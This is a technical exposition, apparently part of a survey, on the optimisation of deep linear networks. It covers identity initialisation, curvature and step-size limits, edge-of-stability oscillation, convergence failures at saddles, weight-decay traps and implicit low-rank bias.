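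*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2016) gives a simple proof that linear residual networks have no bad local minima. It also shows that a deep network whose layers are all close to the identity can approximate any linear map with a positive determinant and a bounded condition number, and that a large loss near the identity implies a large gradient. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (Bartlett, Helmbold and Long, 2018) builds on these last two results.

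For a symmetric target with positive eigenvalues, the layers need to move only slightly. L equal layers together produce an eigenvalue λ when each has the eigenvalue λ^{1/L}. With L = 100, this is 1.023 for λ = 10 and 0.977 for λ = 0.1.

The gradient bound follows from the layer formula. Suppose that the inputs are white, the layers are square, and no layer shrinks any vector to less than 1 − a times its length. Each layer's gradient then has a size of at least (1 − a)^{L−1} times that of the regression gradient. The squared gradient of the whole network is therefore at least

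2L (1 − a)^{2(L−1)} × (the excess loss),

compared with 2 × (the excess loss) in regression. At L = 100 the factor is about 27 if a = 0.01, but only about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁸ if a = 0.5. The layers must stay within a distance of order 1/L of the identity for the bound to be useful at large depth.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that the layers stay that close to the identity if the loss at the identity is below a constant, the network is deep enough and the step size is small enough. Gradient descent then reaches any loss ε in a number of steps polynomial in the depth and dimension and proportional to log(1/ε). The condition on the starting loss limits the result to targets not too far from the identity.

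If the target is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are positive, gradient descent from the identity keeps all the layers equal throughout training, so the network splits into scalar chains that start at 1 and have positive targets. Training then takes a number of steps polynomial in the depth L and the target's condition number, provided that L is at least proportional to the logarithm of that condition number. If a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue, however, gradient descent from the identity never converges to it. Random noise changes this outcome, but training Shamir's scalar chain still takes a number of steps exponential in the depth.

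Bartlett and colleagues prove that a modified algorithm converges for targets that are not symmetric but still turn every vector by less than a right angle, such as a 60-degree rotation. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the end-to-end map back within this right-angle limit if necessary, then rebalances the layers so that they have the same singular values.

Arora and colleagues compared identity and near-zero initialization on their gas-sensor regression problem, using a loss based on the fourth power of the error. The networks had hidden layers of width 1, and they tuned each network's learning rate for the fastest convergence. They drew the near-zero weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 at every depth.

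With these weights, the L = 4 network began to make visible progress only after about 65,000 steps, and the L = 8 network had not moved after 100,000. Every learning rate tried at L = 8 either left the network stuck or made it diverge. The first layer is a vector of 128 weights, so its length starts at about 0.11, and each later layer multiplies the map by a number of size about 0.01. The end-to-end map therefore starts with a length of about 10⁻⁷ at L = 4 and 10⁻¹⁵ at L = 8.

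For the identity start, Arora and colleagues added 1 to the diagonal entries of every matrix, including the first, which is not square. The initial map then copies the first sensor feature to the output, with small random additions. Both deep networks made progress immediately and trained faster than the single-layer model on this loss. The problem Shamir found with negative targets does not arise here, because the first layer is a vector with 128 entries. This vector can turn towards any target without passing through zero, while the single weights in the later layers stay positive.

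## Step size and conditioning near the solution

After a deep linear network leaves its plateau, it approaches the solution much as regression does, with each step multiplying the error in a given direction by a roughly constant factor. These factors depend on the curvature of the loss at the solution. In regression, the curvature depends only on the inputs, but in a network it also depends on the depth and the target.

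### The largest stable step

At a solution of the scalar chain, the product u equals s, and a small change in the weight a_j changes u by s/a_j times as much. The loss therefore has only one non-zero curvature there:

s² × (1/a_1² + ... + 1/a_L²).

The other L − 1 directions are flat because they lead to other solutions. If the weights are balanced, each equals s^{1/L}, and the curvature is

L s^{2−2/L}.

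The largest curvature at a point is its sharpness. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness. With s = 1, this limit at a balanced solution is 2 for regression, 1 at L = 2 and 0.02 at L = 100. Balanced solutions of the chain allow the largest step, because for a fixed product the sum of 1/a_j² is smallest when all the weights have the same size. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) proves that balanced solutions also allow the largest step for square matrices on whitened data, where the strongest mode sets the limit at 2/(L s_max^{2−2/L}).

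For regression with a single output, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that the sharpness of the flattest solution grows in proportion to depth. Sharpness has no upper limit, since a solution becomes arbitrarily sharp if one of its layers is small enough.

A fixed step size also restricts which maps a network can learn. *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* (2018) shows that if gradient descent converges with a large step, the learned map must have small singular values. With a step of 0.1 on whitened data, a balanced network can converge to a mode only if the mode's strength is below 10 at depth L = 2, about 4.1 at L = 3 and 2.4 at L = 5. Linear regression converges with this step for any target.

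For a single mode, tuning the step cancels the effect of depth. Near the balanced solution, each step multiplies the error s − u by about

1 − η L s^{2−2/L}.

Setting η to 1/(L s^{2−2/L}) makes this factor zero at every depth, as η = 1 does for regression on whitened data. With half that step size, each update halves the error, regardless of depth. But the network's best step size depends on s, which is unknown before training.

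### Several modes with one step size

All the modes of a network have to share one step size. The strongest mode limits the step, and the weakest then learns slowly. On whitened data, regression has a condition number of 1. At a balanced solution of the network, the ratio between the curvatures of the strongest and weakest modes is

(s_max/s_min)^{2−2/L}.

The table applies this to two modes with strengths 1 and 0.01. The last column gives the number of steps needed to reduce the weak mode's error a hundredfold, starting with both modes close to their targets and using the best constant step size.

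| Depth L | Curvature of the strong mode | Curvature of the weak mode | Condition number | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 230 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0065 | 464 | 1,070 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 3,980 | 9,170 |
| very large | L | 0.0001 × L | 10,000 | 23,000 |

At the solution, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the preconditioner in the end-to-end equation. Adding the second matrix increases the condition number by the largest factor, and at any depth the condition number is at most the square of the ratio between the modes' singular values.

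This slowness is separate from the plateau near zero, because it remains even if the network starts close to the solution. It does depend on how balanced the layers are. In the chain with L = 2 and imbalance c, the curvature at the solution is sqrt(c² + 4s²). If c is 10 for both modes, their curvatures are 10.2 and 10.0, so the condition number is 1.02. Similarly, the wide orthogonal networks of Hu and colleagues can match regression's convergence rate because their layers stay well conditioned throughout training.

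The full Hessian also has curvatures that link the input direction of one mode to the output direction of another. These lie between the curvatures of the two modes, so they do not change the condition number if the target is square and has full rank. If the target is not square or lacks full rank, some curvatures link a mode to a direction that the map does not use. Only one layer's term contributes to each of these, so the curvature is s^{2−2/L}, without the factor L.

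*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect with whitened inputs and a target whose non-zero singular values are all equal. The non-zero curvatures still fall into two groups, and those in the higher group are L times as large as those in the lower. Simulations from L = 2 to L = 7 closely match this ratio. When the target's non-zero singular values are unequal, the two effects together can raise the condition number to L (s_max/s_min)^{2−2/L}. The extra factor of L slows training only if the starting map has errors in the unused directions. Aligned starting weights avoid these errors, and small random weights keep them small.

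### Inputs that are not whitened

If the inputs are not whitened, their variances multiply the curvatures. Suppose there is one output, and the least-squares solution w points along an eigenvector of the input covariance. The network's curvature is then Lλ‖w‖^{2−2/L} along w and μ‖w‖^{2−2/L} along any other eigenvector, where λ and μ are the input variances in those directions.

For two input directions with variances 1 and 0.01, regression has a condition number of 100. At L = 5, the network's condition number is 500 if w lies along the high-variance direction and 20 if it lies along the low-variance one. Depth can therefore improve conditioning when the target depends mainly on low-variance directions.

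*Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) gives an upper bound on the condition number of the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when the prediction errors are zero. When the hidden layers are wider than the input and the output, the bound is the condition number of the input covariance, κ, times a weighted average over the layers. Each layer's term in the average is the squared condition number of the product of the layers above it, times the squared condition number of the product of the layers below it.

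At a balanced solution with a square, invertible target, every term in this average is the same, and the bound becomes

κ × (s_max/s_min)^{2−2/L},

where s_max and s_min are now the singular values of the least-squares map. The network reaches the bound if its strongest mode reads the input direction with the highest variance and its weakest mode the one with the lowest. If both ratios are 100, the condition number at L = 2 is 10,000, compared with 100 for regression.

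Zhao and colleagues also measured the condition number at the start of training, using whitened digit images and Gaussian weights. At a fixed width, the condition number grew roughly with the square of the depth. Widening the layers in proportion to depth slowed this growth, and a large enough ratio of width to depth reversed it. Adding the identity to every layer, as residual networks do, also lowered the condition number. These measurements apply mainly to early training, since the layers change as the network learns.

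### Learning time at large depth

If the starting product is the same at every depth, the number of steps levels off as layers are added. The mode equation and the stable step size together explain why. If the step is a fraction c of the inverse curvature at the solution, η = c/(L s^{2−2/L}), each step changes the mode's strength by about

c × (u/s)^{2−2/L} × (s − u).

The factor L cancels, but the exponent still depends on depth. At L = 2, a weak mode grows by a constant percentage per step, so the number of steps it takes to grow depends only on the logarithm of s/u_0, where u_0 is its starting strength. As L tends to infinity, the exponent approaches 2 and the mode initially gains only c u²/s per step, so it takes about s/(c u_0) extra steps.

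Saxe and colleagues derived this finite delay and tested it on handwritten digits. They used the same range of depths and tuned the step size in the same way as in their comparison of starting weights, but started each network with its modes aligned to the data at a strength of 0.001. As predicted, the number of steps rose with depth and then levelled off, and the best step size fell as 1/L.

The derivation assumes a fixed starting product, aligned modes, equal weights across layers, and a step size tuned separately at each depth. It also assumes that the inputs are whitened or at least vary along the modes' input directions.

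The delay is longer when there are several modes, because the strongest one sets the step size. In the limit of infinite depth, a mode of strength s then needs about s_max²/(c s u_0) steps to leave the neighbourhood of zero. If the strongest mode is 100 times the weakest and both start at the same u_0, the weakest needs 100 times as many steps as the strongest. Saxe and colleagues' threshold corresponded to nearly complete learning, which a network can reach before it has finished learning every weak mode.

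The best constant step size is a compromise because the curvature changes during training. In the chain with L = 3 and s = 1, the largest positive curvature is 0.1 when all the weights are 0.1, but 3 at the solution. A step size small enough for the end of training is therefore much smaller than it needs to be on the plateau. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) accounts for this change in networks with L = 2. It bounds the local curvature using the current loss and the starting weights, proves that the loss falls exponentially, and uses the bounds to derive a step size that worked better in its experiments.

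The largest step size with a convergence guarantee can be much smaller than the stability limit. For the chain with L = 3 and s = 1, started close to zero with balanced weights, a formula by Nguegnang and colleagues guarantees convergence for step sizes up to about 0.006, while the stability limit at the solution is 0.67. In deep networks, the largest step size their formula allows shrinks as 1/L³, while the stability limit shrinks only as 1/L.

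### Steps above the stability limit

Regression diverges if the step size exceeds its limit. On whitened data the limit is 2, and a step of 2.2 multiplies the error by −1.2 each time. The chain with L = 2 and s = 1 has a limit of 1, but it can oscillate instead of diverging when the step is larger. With a step of 1.1 and equal weights, the product settles into alternating between 0.66 and 1.25.

The chain's curvature is smaller below the target than above it, so the chain does not diverge. A step from 0.66 reduces the size of the error by 27%, the next step, from 1.25, increases it by 37%, and the two changes cancel.

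*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that in linear networks with L = 2, this alternation grows continuously from zero as the step size passes the limit. In the example, a step of 1.01 makes the product alternate between 0.90 and 1.09. Above a step of about 1.24, the product cycles through four values instead of two. Ghosh and colleagues find the same sequence of doublings in deeper networks, eventually leading to chaos. If the weights start equal and small, the chain stays bounded up to a step of 2, twice its stability limit.

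In a network with several modes, only those whose limit is below the step size keep oscillating. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network with L = 3 on a 50 × 50 target of rank 3, with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The step-size limits for these modes are 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. At step sizes between the first two limits, only the strongest mode oscillates permanently, and above 0.0356 all three do. When only the stronger modes oscillate, the weaker ones still converge, so most of the map can be correct even though the loss stops improving.

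Large steps also change which solution the network approaches. At L = 2, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(s − u)². This factor approaches 1 as the error vanishes, so ordinary training leaves some imbalance behind. Permanent oscillation keeps the error away from zero, so the imbalance continues to shrink. In the example with a step of 1.1, a small imbalance shrinks by about 20% every two steps. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the gap between layers also shrinks at greater depth if the step is no more than about 1.4 times the limit, the starting weights are small enough, and the last layer starts at zero.

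The network therefore moves towards balanced weights, where the sharpness is lowest. Reducing the step size afterwards lets it settle there, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest. A large imbalance can be better for some purposes, though, because it can give all the modes similar curvatures.

A step can also be too large for gradient descent to converge to the solution that gradient flow would reach, but small enough for it to converge to a flatter one. In the chain with L = 2, s = 1 and c = 10, gradient flow leads to a solution with sharpness 10.2, but gradient descent with a step of η = 0.5 can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η = 4. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) studies this effect in scalar chains by tracking the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. Under certain conditions,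 gradient descent converges to a solution with sharpness just below 2/η.

If the loss is still large when this tracked sharpness crosses 2/η, training can end at a much flatter solution. This happened in a chain with L = 4 and η = 0.2, where the loss was 5.1 at the crossing.

Parallel networks can also reduce sharpness by dividing the target among their paths. Suppose two chains with L = 3 add their outputs to reach a target of 1. The sharpness is 3 if one chain produces the whole output, but 2.38 if each produces half. Gradient descent with a step size between 0.67 and 0.84 can therefore settle only at the more equal solutions. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports this tendency for networks with several parallel paths.

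Near the largest step size that still converges, the result can depend erratically on the starting weights. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) calculates this step size exactly for scalar-vector factorisation, a simple problem with L = 2. Near it, tiny changes in the starting weights lead to different solutions, and the boundary between starts that converge and starts that do not is a fractal with estimated dimension 1.249. In linear regression with a unique solution, the starting weights affect neither the solution nor which step sizes converge.

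These results matter beyond linear networks because ordinary neural networks often train at the "edge of stability", where sharpness has risen to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly. A balanced deep linear network on whitened data reaches the edge of stability only if L s_max^{2−2/L} exceeds 2/η, so greater depth and stronger modes make it more likely.

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced the pattern with a deep linear network that has one unit per hidden layer. They trained it to tell apart 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and the sharpness rose further in deeper networks and when they used more photographs. They explain the effect of more photographs with dataset difficulty, Q, which is the squared length of the shortest vector that fits the data. At a balanced solution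 with L = 2, the sharpness is at least √Q times the largest input variance, and Q grows as the network has to fit more examples.

With L = 2 and two training examples, the sharpness reached 2/η and then oscillated with shrinking amplitude. Yoo and colleagues found that this shrinking depends on rounding errors. With higher numerical precision, the loss can blow up instead.

### Layers that update at different times

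The sharpness has a factor of L because all the layers move at once. If only one weight of the balanced chain moves, the curvature is s^{2−2/L}. When all L weights move together, their effects on the product add up, so the curvature is L times as large.

Vastola (2026), in *On the Stability of Learning*, studies a chain in which each weight receives noisy gradients at its own random times, as synapses in a brain might. If the gradients arrive too rarely, each update has to be large to keep the same average speed. The variance of the weights then grows without limit, even though their average still converges. Near the balanced solution, and without weight decay, the arrival rate must exceed

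(v/2) s^{2−2/L},

where v is the variance of the input and the rate counts arrivals per unit of learning time. With s = 1, the threshold is v/2 at every depth. With s = 2, it rises from v/2 at L = 1 to v at L = 2, and it approaches 2v as L tends to infinity. Depth therefore has only a mild effect on this kind of stability, whereas the largest stable step of ordinary gradient descent keeps shrinking as 1/L.

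## When training ends at a different linear map

Gradient descent on the regression loss ends at the least-squares map if that map is unique and the steps are small enough. A deep linear network with wide enough layers usually ends there too. It ends elsewhere if it starts at one of a few bad settings of the weights, if a layer is too narrow, or if the loss includes weight decay. When several maps fit the data perfectly, the network and the regression may also end at different ones.

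### Starts with the wrong sign

The scalar chain with L = 2 and a target of −1 has the loss 1/2 (a_1 a_2 + 1)². If both weights start at 1, their gradients are equal, so the weights stay equal and their product is a square, which cannot be negative. With small steps, both weights shrink towards zero, and training ends at the saddle at the origin with a loss of 0.5. A regression weight that starts at 1 moves through zero to −1.

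This failure occurs only if the two weights start exactly equal. If they start at 1 and 1.01, their product reaches −0.5 after about 5 units of time, compared with 1.4 for regression. If they start at 1 and 1.000001, the product takes about 14 units. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between the starting weights adds only 2.3 units.

Layers that start at the identity also stay equal to one another. This is why, in Bartlett and colleagues' result, the network never reaches a symmetric target with a negative eigenvalue. On whitened data, if the target has eigenvalues 2 and −1, training with small steps ends at a map with eigenvalues 2 and 0. If the number of layers L is even, the product is an even power of a symmetric matrix and cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so no step size helps.

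A vector can reverse direction by rotating, without passing through zero. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer*, work out where gradient flow ends from any balanced start when some layer has a single unit, as in every network with one output. They assume whitened data and modes with different singular values. Because of the single-unit layer, the end-to-end map has one input direction and one output direction. The endpoint depends on a sum for each mode, which is the cosine of the angle between the map's initial input direction and the mode's, plus the corresponding cosine for the output directions. If the map does not start at zero, training ends at the strongest mode for which this sum is non-zero. If the sum is zero for every mode, the map shrinks to zero.

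The sum is zero when the map contains none of the mode, or contains it with the sign reversed. A network that starts exactly on the second mode therefore stays on it and never learns the strongest mode. With one output there is only one mode, and training fails only if the map starts in exactly the opposite direction to the target. A random start almost never does this when there are at least two inputs, but with a single input there are only two possible directions, and one of them is wrong.

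Training that starts close to a failing initialization succeeds, but slowly. For L ≥ 3, Chen and colleagues' bound on the time needed to turn around grows as a power of one over the strongest mode's sum, and the exponent increases with depth. When they simulated gradient descent at L = 6 from such initializations, it stalled for long periods near the saddles.

### How rare the failures are

For the scalar chain, the conservation law shows that almost every start succeeds under gradient flow. "Almost every" means all starts except a set with zero volume, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting. Gradient flow on the chain always converges to a critical point, and at every saddle at least two weights are zero. If training ends at a saddle, the difference between the squares of those two weights is zero. The conservation law keeps this difference constant,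 so it was also zero at the start. Training can therefore fail only if two weights start with exactly the same size. This holds at every depth, but it doesn't rule out the exponential training times that Shamir found.

Matrices are harder because two layers can have the same singular values in the limit without starting that way. Nguegnang and colleagues extend an earlier theorem about gradient flow to gradient descent. From almost every starting point, training converges to a critical point whose end-to-end map is the best among maps of some rank k. Their theorem requires inputs that vary in every direction and steps small enough for the whole region the starting weights come from. The step size must either stay constant or shrink to zero no faster than 1/n, where n is the number of steps.

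For L = 2, they prove that k is the highest rank that the data and the layer widths allow, so the network reaches the lowest loss. For L ≥ 3, the theorem does not determine k, which could even be 0. In the earlier example with modes 3, 2 and 1, training therefore ends at a loss of 7, 2.5, 0.5 or 0. The theorem excludes the losses 6.5, 5, 4.5 and 2, where all the saddles are strict.

The gap comes from the method of proof, which relies on gradient descent almost never ending at a strict saddle. For L ≥ 3, the best map of rank k can also occur at a non-strict saddle, which this argument does not rule out. Nguegnang and colleagues conjecture that k is always as large as possible.

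Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, prove part of what is missing. They zoom in on a saddle until the first non-constant term of the loss dominates, then study that term on a small sphere around the saddle. In the chain with L = 3 and s = 1, the term is −a_1 a_2 a_3. On the sphere, it is lowest at four points, highest at four others, and has saddles at the six points where the axes cross the sphere.

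The loss cannot rise during training, so weights that converge to the origin must approach it from directions in which the loss is no lower than at the origin. Those directions are the highest points and the saddles on the sphere. Both are unstable, because a small sideways change in the weights sends them towards one of the low points, where they move away from the origin. The starting weights that converge to the origin therefore form a set with zero volume.

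Achour and colleagues prove this for gradient flow at any saddle where each of these directions is unstable and all the critical points on the sphere are isolated. The second condition generally fails when hidden layers have more than one unit, because rotating the hidden units leaves the loss unchanged, so the critical points on the sphere form continuous families. For matrices, they prove that the origin meets the first condition whenever inputs and targets are correlated, and they conjecture that the second is unnecessary.

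The later saddles would remain a problem even if the conjecture were true. Achour and colleagues verify the first condition only at saddles where two or more layers are entirely zero. This excludes the later saddles, because no layer is zero once the end-to-end map contains a mode.

### Starts that guarantee the regression solution

Stronger conditions on the initial weights rule out every saddle and bound the training time. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) gives two such conditions for whitened data. The layers must start close to balanced, and the starting loss must be lower than the loss of any map without full rank.

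On whitened data, the loss depends only on the Frobenius distance between the map W and the target M. The nearest map to M without full rank is σ_min away, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of M. The condition on the loss therefore means that W starts within σ_min − c of M, for some c > 0. Gradient descent with small steps never raises the loss, so W stays within that distance and its singular values never fall below c.

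This keeps the preconditioner in the end-to-end equation from vanishing, because its eigenvalues are then at least c^{2−2/L}. After allowing for imperfect balance and finite steps, Arora and colleagues prove that the loss falls below ε within

(1 / (η c^{2−2/L})) × log(starting loss / ε)

steps, provided that the step size η is small enough. In a short proof for gradient flow and exactly balanced layers, Cohen and Razin extend the guarantee to any loss whose curvature in W has a positive lower bound. This includes regression on data that are not whitened, if the inputs vary in every direction.

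The theorem's limit on the step size is very conservative. For the chain with L = 3 and s = 1, if the product starts at 0.5, then c = 0.5 and the theorem allows a step size of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. It guarantees a hundredfold reduction of the loss after 19 million steps. If the weights start equal, three steps of size 0.3 achieve the same reduction.

The condition on the starting loss is also strict. If the target has modes 3, 2 and 1, the zero map is 3.7 away from it and the nearest map without full rank is 1 away. Starting near zero therefore violates the condition whenever the target has two or more modes. With one output, zero is the only map without full rank, so W only has to start closer to the target than zero is, and about half of all small random starts do. The result of Chen and colleagues covers nearly all of the other half, but only for gradient flow and exact balance. With square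 layers that start at the identity, any target within 0.5 of the identity satisfies both conditions.

Arora and colleagues also show that neither condition can be dropped. If L is even, then for any given step size there are unbalanced starts that satisfy the condition on the loss, but from which the loss never falls below some positive value. This is because the sharpness has no upper limit when layers are unbalanced, so any fixed step size is too large for some starts. Perfectly balanced starts can also fail at every step size if the starting loss is too high. For example, the identity start fails when the target has a negative eigenvalue. Many starts that violate both conditions still succeed.

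To test whether balance helps, Arora and colleagues trained networks with L = 3 and L = 8 and hidden layers of width 32 on whitened gas-sensor data. They drew the entries of each layer independently from a Gaussian and tuned the learning rate for each standard deviation. The network with L = 3 converged within a few hundred steps over a range of standard deviations. At L = 8, only a narrow range of standard deviations worked, and outside it many runs had not converged after a million steps.

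They then drew the whole end-to-end map at random and split it into perfectly balanced layers. Both networks now converged quickly for nearly every standard deviation, with L = 3 slightly ahead. Drawing the map directly also stops its size from depending exponentially on depth, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from balance and how much from a reasonable starting size.

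### Narrow layers

A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output limits the rank of the end-to-end map, so the network can end at a different map from linear regression even when training succeeds. Eftekhari (2020) explains in *Training Linear Neural Networks* that if the narrowest layer has r units, the network's lowest possible loss is the lowest loss of any linear map of rank at most r.

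On whitened data, this map keeps the r strongest modes and drops the others. With modes of strength 3, 2 and 1, a layer of width 1 leaves an excess loss of 2.5 over regression, and a layer of width 2 leaves 0.5. A wide network can also stall at these losses, but for the narrow networks they are the global minima.

If the data are not whitened, the network keeps the directions in which the regression's predictions vary most, and these may not correspond to the largest singular values of the regression matrix. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 0.01. The first target equals the first input, and the second target is 5 times the second input. The regression matrix has singular values 1 and 5, but its predictions have variances 1 and 0.25. A network with a layer of width 1 therefore learns the first target and outputs zero for the second.

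For networks with a layer of width 1, Eftekhari proved that gradient flow finds the best low-rank map from almost every balanced start in a certain region, where the initial map is large enough and already correlates positively with the strongest mode. Chen and colleagues then removed the restriction to that region. Eftekhari calls the extension to wider bottlenecks a challenging open problem, but for L = 2, the theorem by Nguegnang and colleagues already covers any width.

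### Weight decay and the trap at zero

With weight decay of strength μ, the loss of the scalar chain is

1/2 (s − a_1 ... a_L)² + (μ/2)(a_1² + ... + a_L²).

For a positive target s, the behaviour at zero depends on the depth:

- L = 1: the slope at zero is −s for any μ, so zero is never a critical point. Regression ends at s/(1 + μ).
- L = 2: the curvatures at zero are μ − s along (1, 1) and μ + s along (1, −1). Zero is a saddle if μ is below s. Otherwise it is the global minimum.
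- L ≥ 3: the curvature at zero is μ in every direction, so zero is a local minimum for any positive μ, as in the earlier example with three weights.

A penalty on the product u explains the difference. Among all weights with the product u, the sum of squares is smallest when they all have the same size, and its value is then L|u|^{2/L}. The chain with weight decay therefore has the same lowest loss as a single weight u with the penalty

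(μL/2) |u|^{2/L}.

At L = 1 the penalty is squared, so it is flat at zero. At L = 2 it is μ|u|, whose slope of μ next to zero can outweigh the slope s of the original loss. For L ≥ 3 the penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so its slope always outweighs s close enough to zero.

When the end-to-end map is a matrix and the layers are wide enough, the same argument applies to its singular values. The equivalent penalty is μL/2 times the sum of σ^{2/L} over the singular values σ. At L = 2, this is μ times the sum of the singular values, or nuclear norm, which statisticians penalize to encourage low rank.

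On whitened data, the penalty acts on each mode separately. The table shows the strengths at the lowest total loss for μ = 0.05.

| Singular value of the mode | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0 |

Regression shrinks every mode by the same percentage. A deeper network shrinks strong modes less and removes weak ones altogether.

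At L = 3, zero becomes the global minimum for a mode once μ exceeds about 0.40 s^{4/3}. Below that value a better minimum exists, but training may not find it. If all the weights start at the same small positive size a, the penalty pulls each one down at speed μa while the data push it up at about s a^{L−1}. The weights shrink to zero if a is less than about

(μ/s)^{1/(L−2)}.

With μ = 0.0001 and s = 1, this threshold is 0.0001 at L = 3, 0.046 at L = 5, 0.32 at L = 10 and 0.60 at L = 20. A weight decay that hardly matters in a shallow chain can therefore stop a deep one from learning anything. Weight decay also eliminates weak modes more easily. At L = 3, with the same μ and all weights starting at 0.01, any mode with a singular value below 0.01 disappears.

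Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove the corresponding results for networks with one output and any data, including networks whose hidden units receive random noise during training. In their results, the length of the average of y x over the data replaces s. Their estimate of the size of the trap contains the same exponent, 1/(L − 2).

The trap also appears in nonlinear networks. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with L = 3 and hidden layers of width 32 on artificial tasks, using a standard random initialisation. When the correlation between inputs and targets was weak enough, networks with tanh units and networks with rectified linear units, which set negative numbers to zero, stayed stuck at the solution that always outputs zero. A linear regressor beat that solution whenever the correlation was nonzero. When the task was classifying small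 photographs, strong weight decay reduced an 18-layer network to the level of a model that ignores its input, but it never did this to a linear regressor.

### When several maps fit perfectly

With fewer examples than input dimensions, many maps fit perfectly, and regression from zero converges to the smallest-norm one. A deep linear network that starts from small weights and fits the data converges to nearly the same map. The gradient for the first layer, W_1, is A^T G, where A is the product of the other layers and G is the regression gradient. The rows of G are combinations of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of W_1 outside the span of the inputs. That part, multiplied by A, contributes to the end-to-end map, but its contribution vanishes as the starting weights shrink. The smallest-norm map is the only perfect fit with no part outside the span.

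At ordinary starting sizes, the network keeps more of its random start than regression does, because its upper layers grow during training. With L = 2 and starting weights of order 0.01, the part of the map left over from the random start is of order 0.01 once the second layer has grown to order 1. In a regression that starts from the same product, the leftover part is of order 0.0001.

The two models differ more when the data include only some entries of the outputs. Cohen and Razin treat this as matrix sensing, the task of finding a matrix from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. If each measurement is a single entry, the task is matrix completion. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 1) and second row (1, ?). Linear regression initialized at zero never updates the unobserved entry, so it stays 0. The completed matrix has rank 2, with singular values 1.62 and 0.62.

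A deep linear network fills in the missing entry with a number close to 1. At the zero map, the regression gradient is minus the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the mode with the larger singular value, 1.62, grows first. As the starting weights shrink, the path out of the origin approaches that of a network with one hidden unit per layer, as Jacot and colleagues proved for L = 2 and L = 3. Such a network can compute only maps of rank at most one, and from this starting direction it converges to the matrix with every entry equal to 1. The loss is then zero, so training stops before the second mode has grown.

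This bias towards low rank helps if the true matrix has low rank, as it often does when a few hidden factors determine all the entries, and it can hurt otherwise. The network is also not guaranteed to find the lowest-rank fit, and Cohen and Razin note that finding it is NP-hard in general. With enough suitable measurements, however, the lowest-rank fit also has the smallest nuclear norm, so convex optimisation can find it. By the penalty derived above, the global minimum at L = 2 approaches this same fit as weight decay shrinks to zero.

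Depth matters less in binary classification. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the network has one output, and some linear map classifies every example correctly. The logistic loss, the average of ln(1 + e^{−y W x}), then approaches zero only as W grows without limit, so only the direction of W can converge. With L = 1, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the largest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

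Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that deep linear networks converge to the same direction under gradient flow, and under gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps. They assume that the examples nearest the boundary span the input space. Their proof shows that each layer approaches a matrix of rank one and that neighbouring layers line up. When every layer has norm 1, their product can be any vector of length at most 1, so keeping the layers small favours the same direction as keeping the product small. In a test on artificial data, networks with L = 1 and L = 4 converged to the same boundary.

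The theorem also requires the starting loss to be no higher than the zero map's. Ji and Telgarsky show that training may otherwise never reach zero loss. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, a chain with weights 1 and −1 starts at a loss of 1.31. Its weights shrink to zero together, and the loss levels off at 0.69. A single weight that starts at −1 crosses zero and keeps growing, so its loss goes to zero.

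## Losses and data on which extra layers speed training up

In a balanced network with one output, the end-to-end equation multiplies the regression gradient by ‖W‖^{2−2/L}. This factor grows as the map W grows, so it acts like an increasing step size. It speeds up training if the loss becomes flatter as W grows, because longer steps are then still stable. The fourth-power loss flattens near its minimum, but the curvature of the squared loss in W is constant.

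### Two coordinates with very different targets

Arora and colleagues illustrate the speed-up with a regression on two examples. The input (1, 0) has the target y_1 and the input (0, 1) has the target y_2, so the best weights are w_1 = y_1 and w_2 = y_2. The loss is the sum of (w_i − y_i)^q / q over the two examples, where q is an even number. A regression step of size η multiplies the error Δ_i = w_i − y_i by

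1 − η Δ_i^{q−2}.

With squared loss (q = 2), this factor is 1 − η for both coordinates, whatever their targets, so a single step with η = 1 solves the problem.

With q = 4, the factor depends on the error. Suppose y_1 = 1000, y_2 = 1 and both weights start near zero. The first coordinate diverges unless η is below 2/y_1², or 0.000002. With η just below this limit, the second coordinate needs about 25 million steps to reduce its error from 1 to 0.1. On its own, it could use a step size of 1 and finish in one step.

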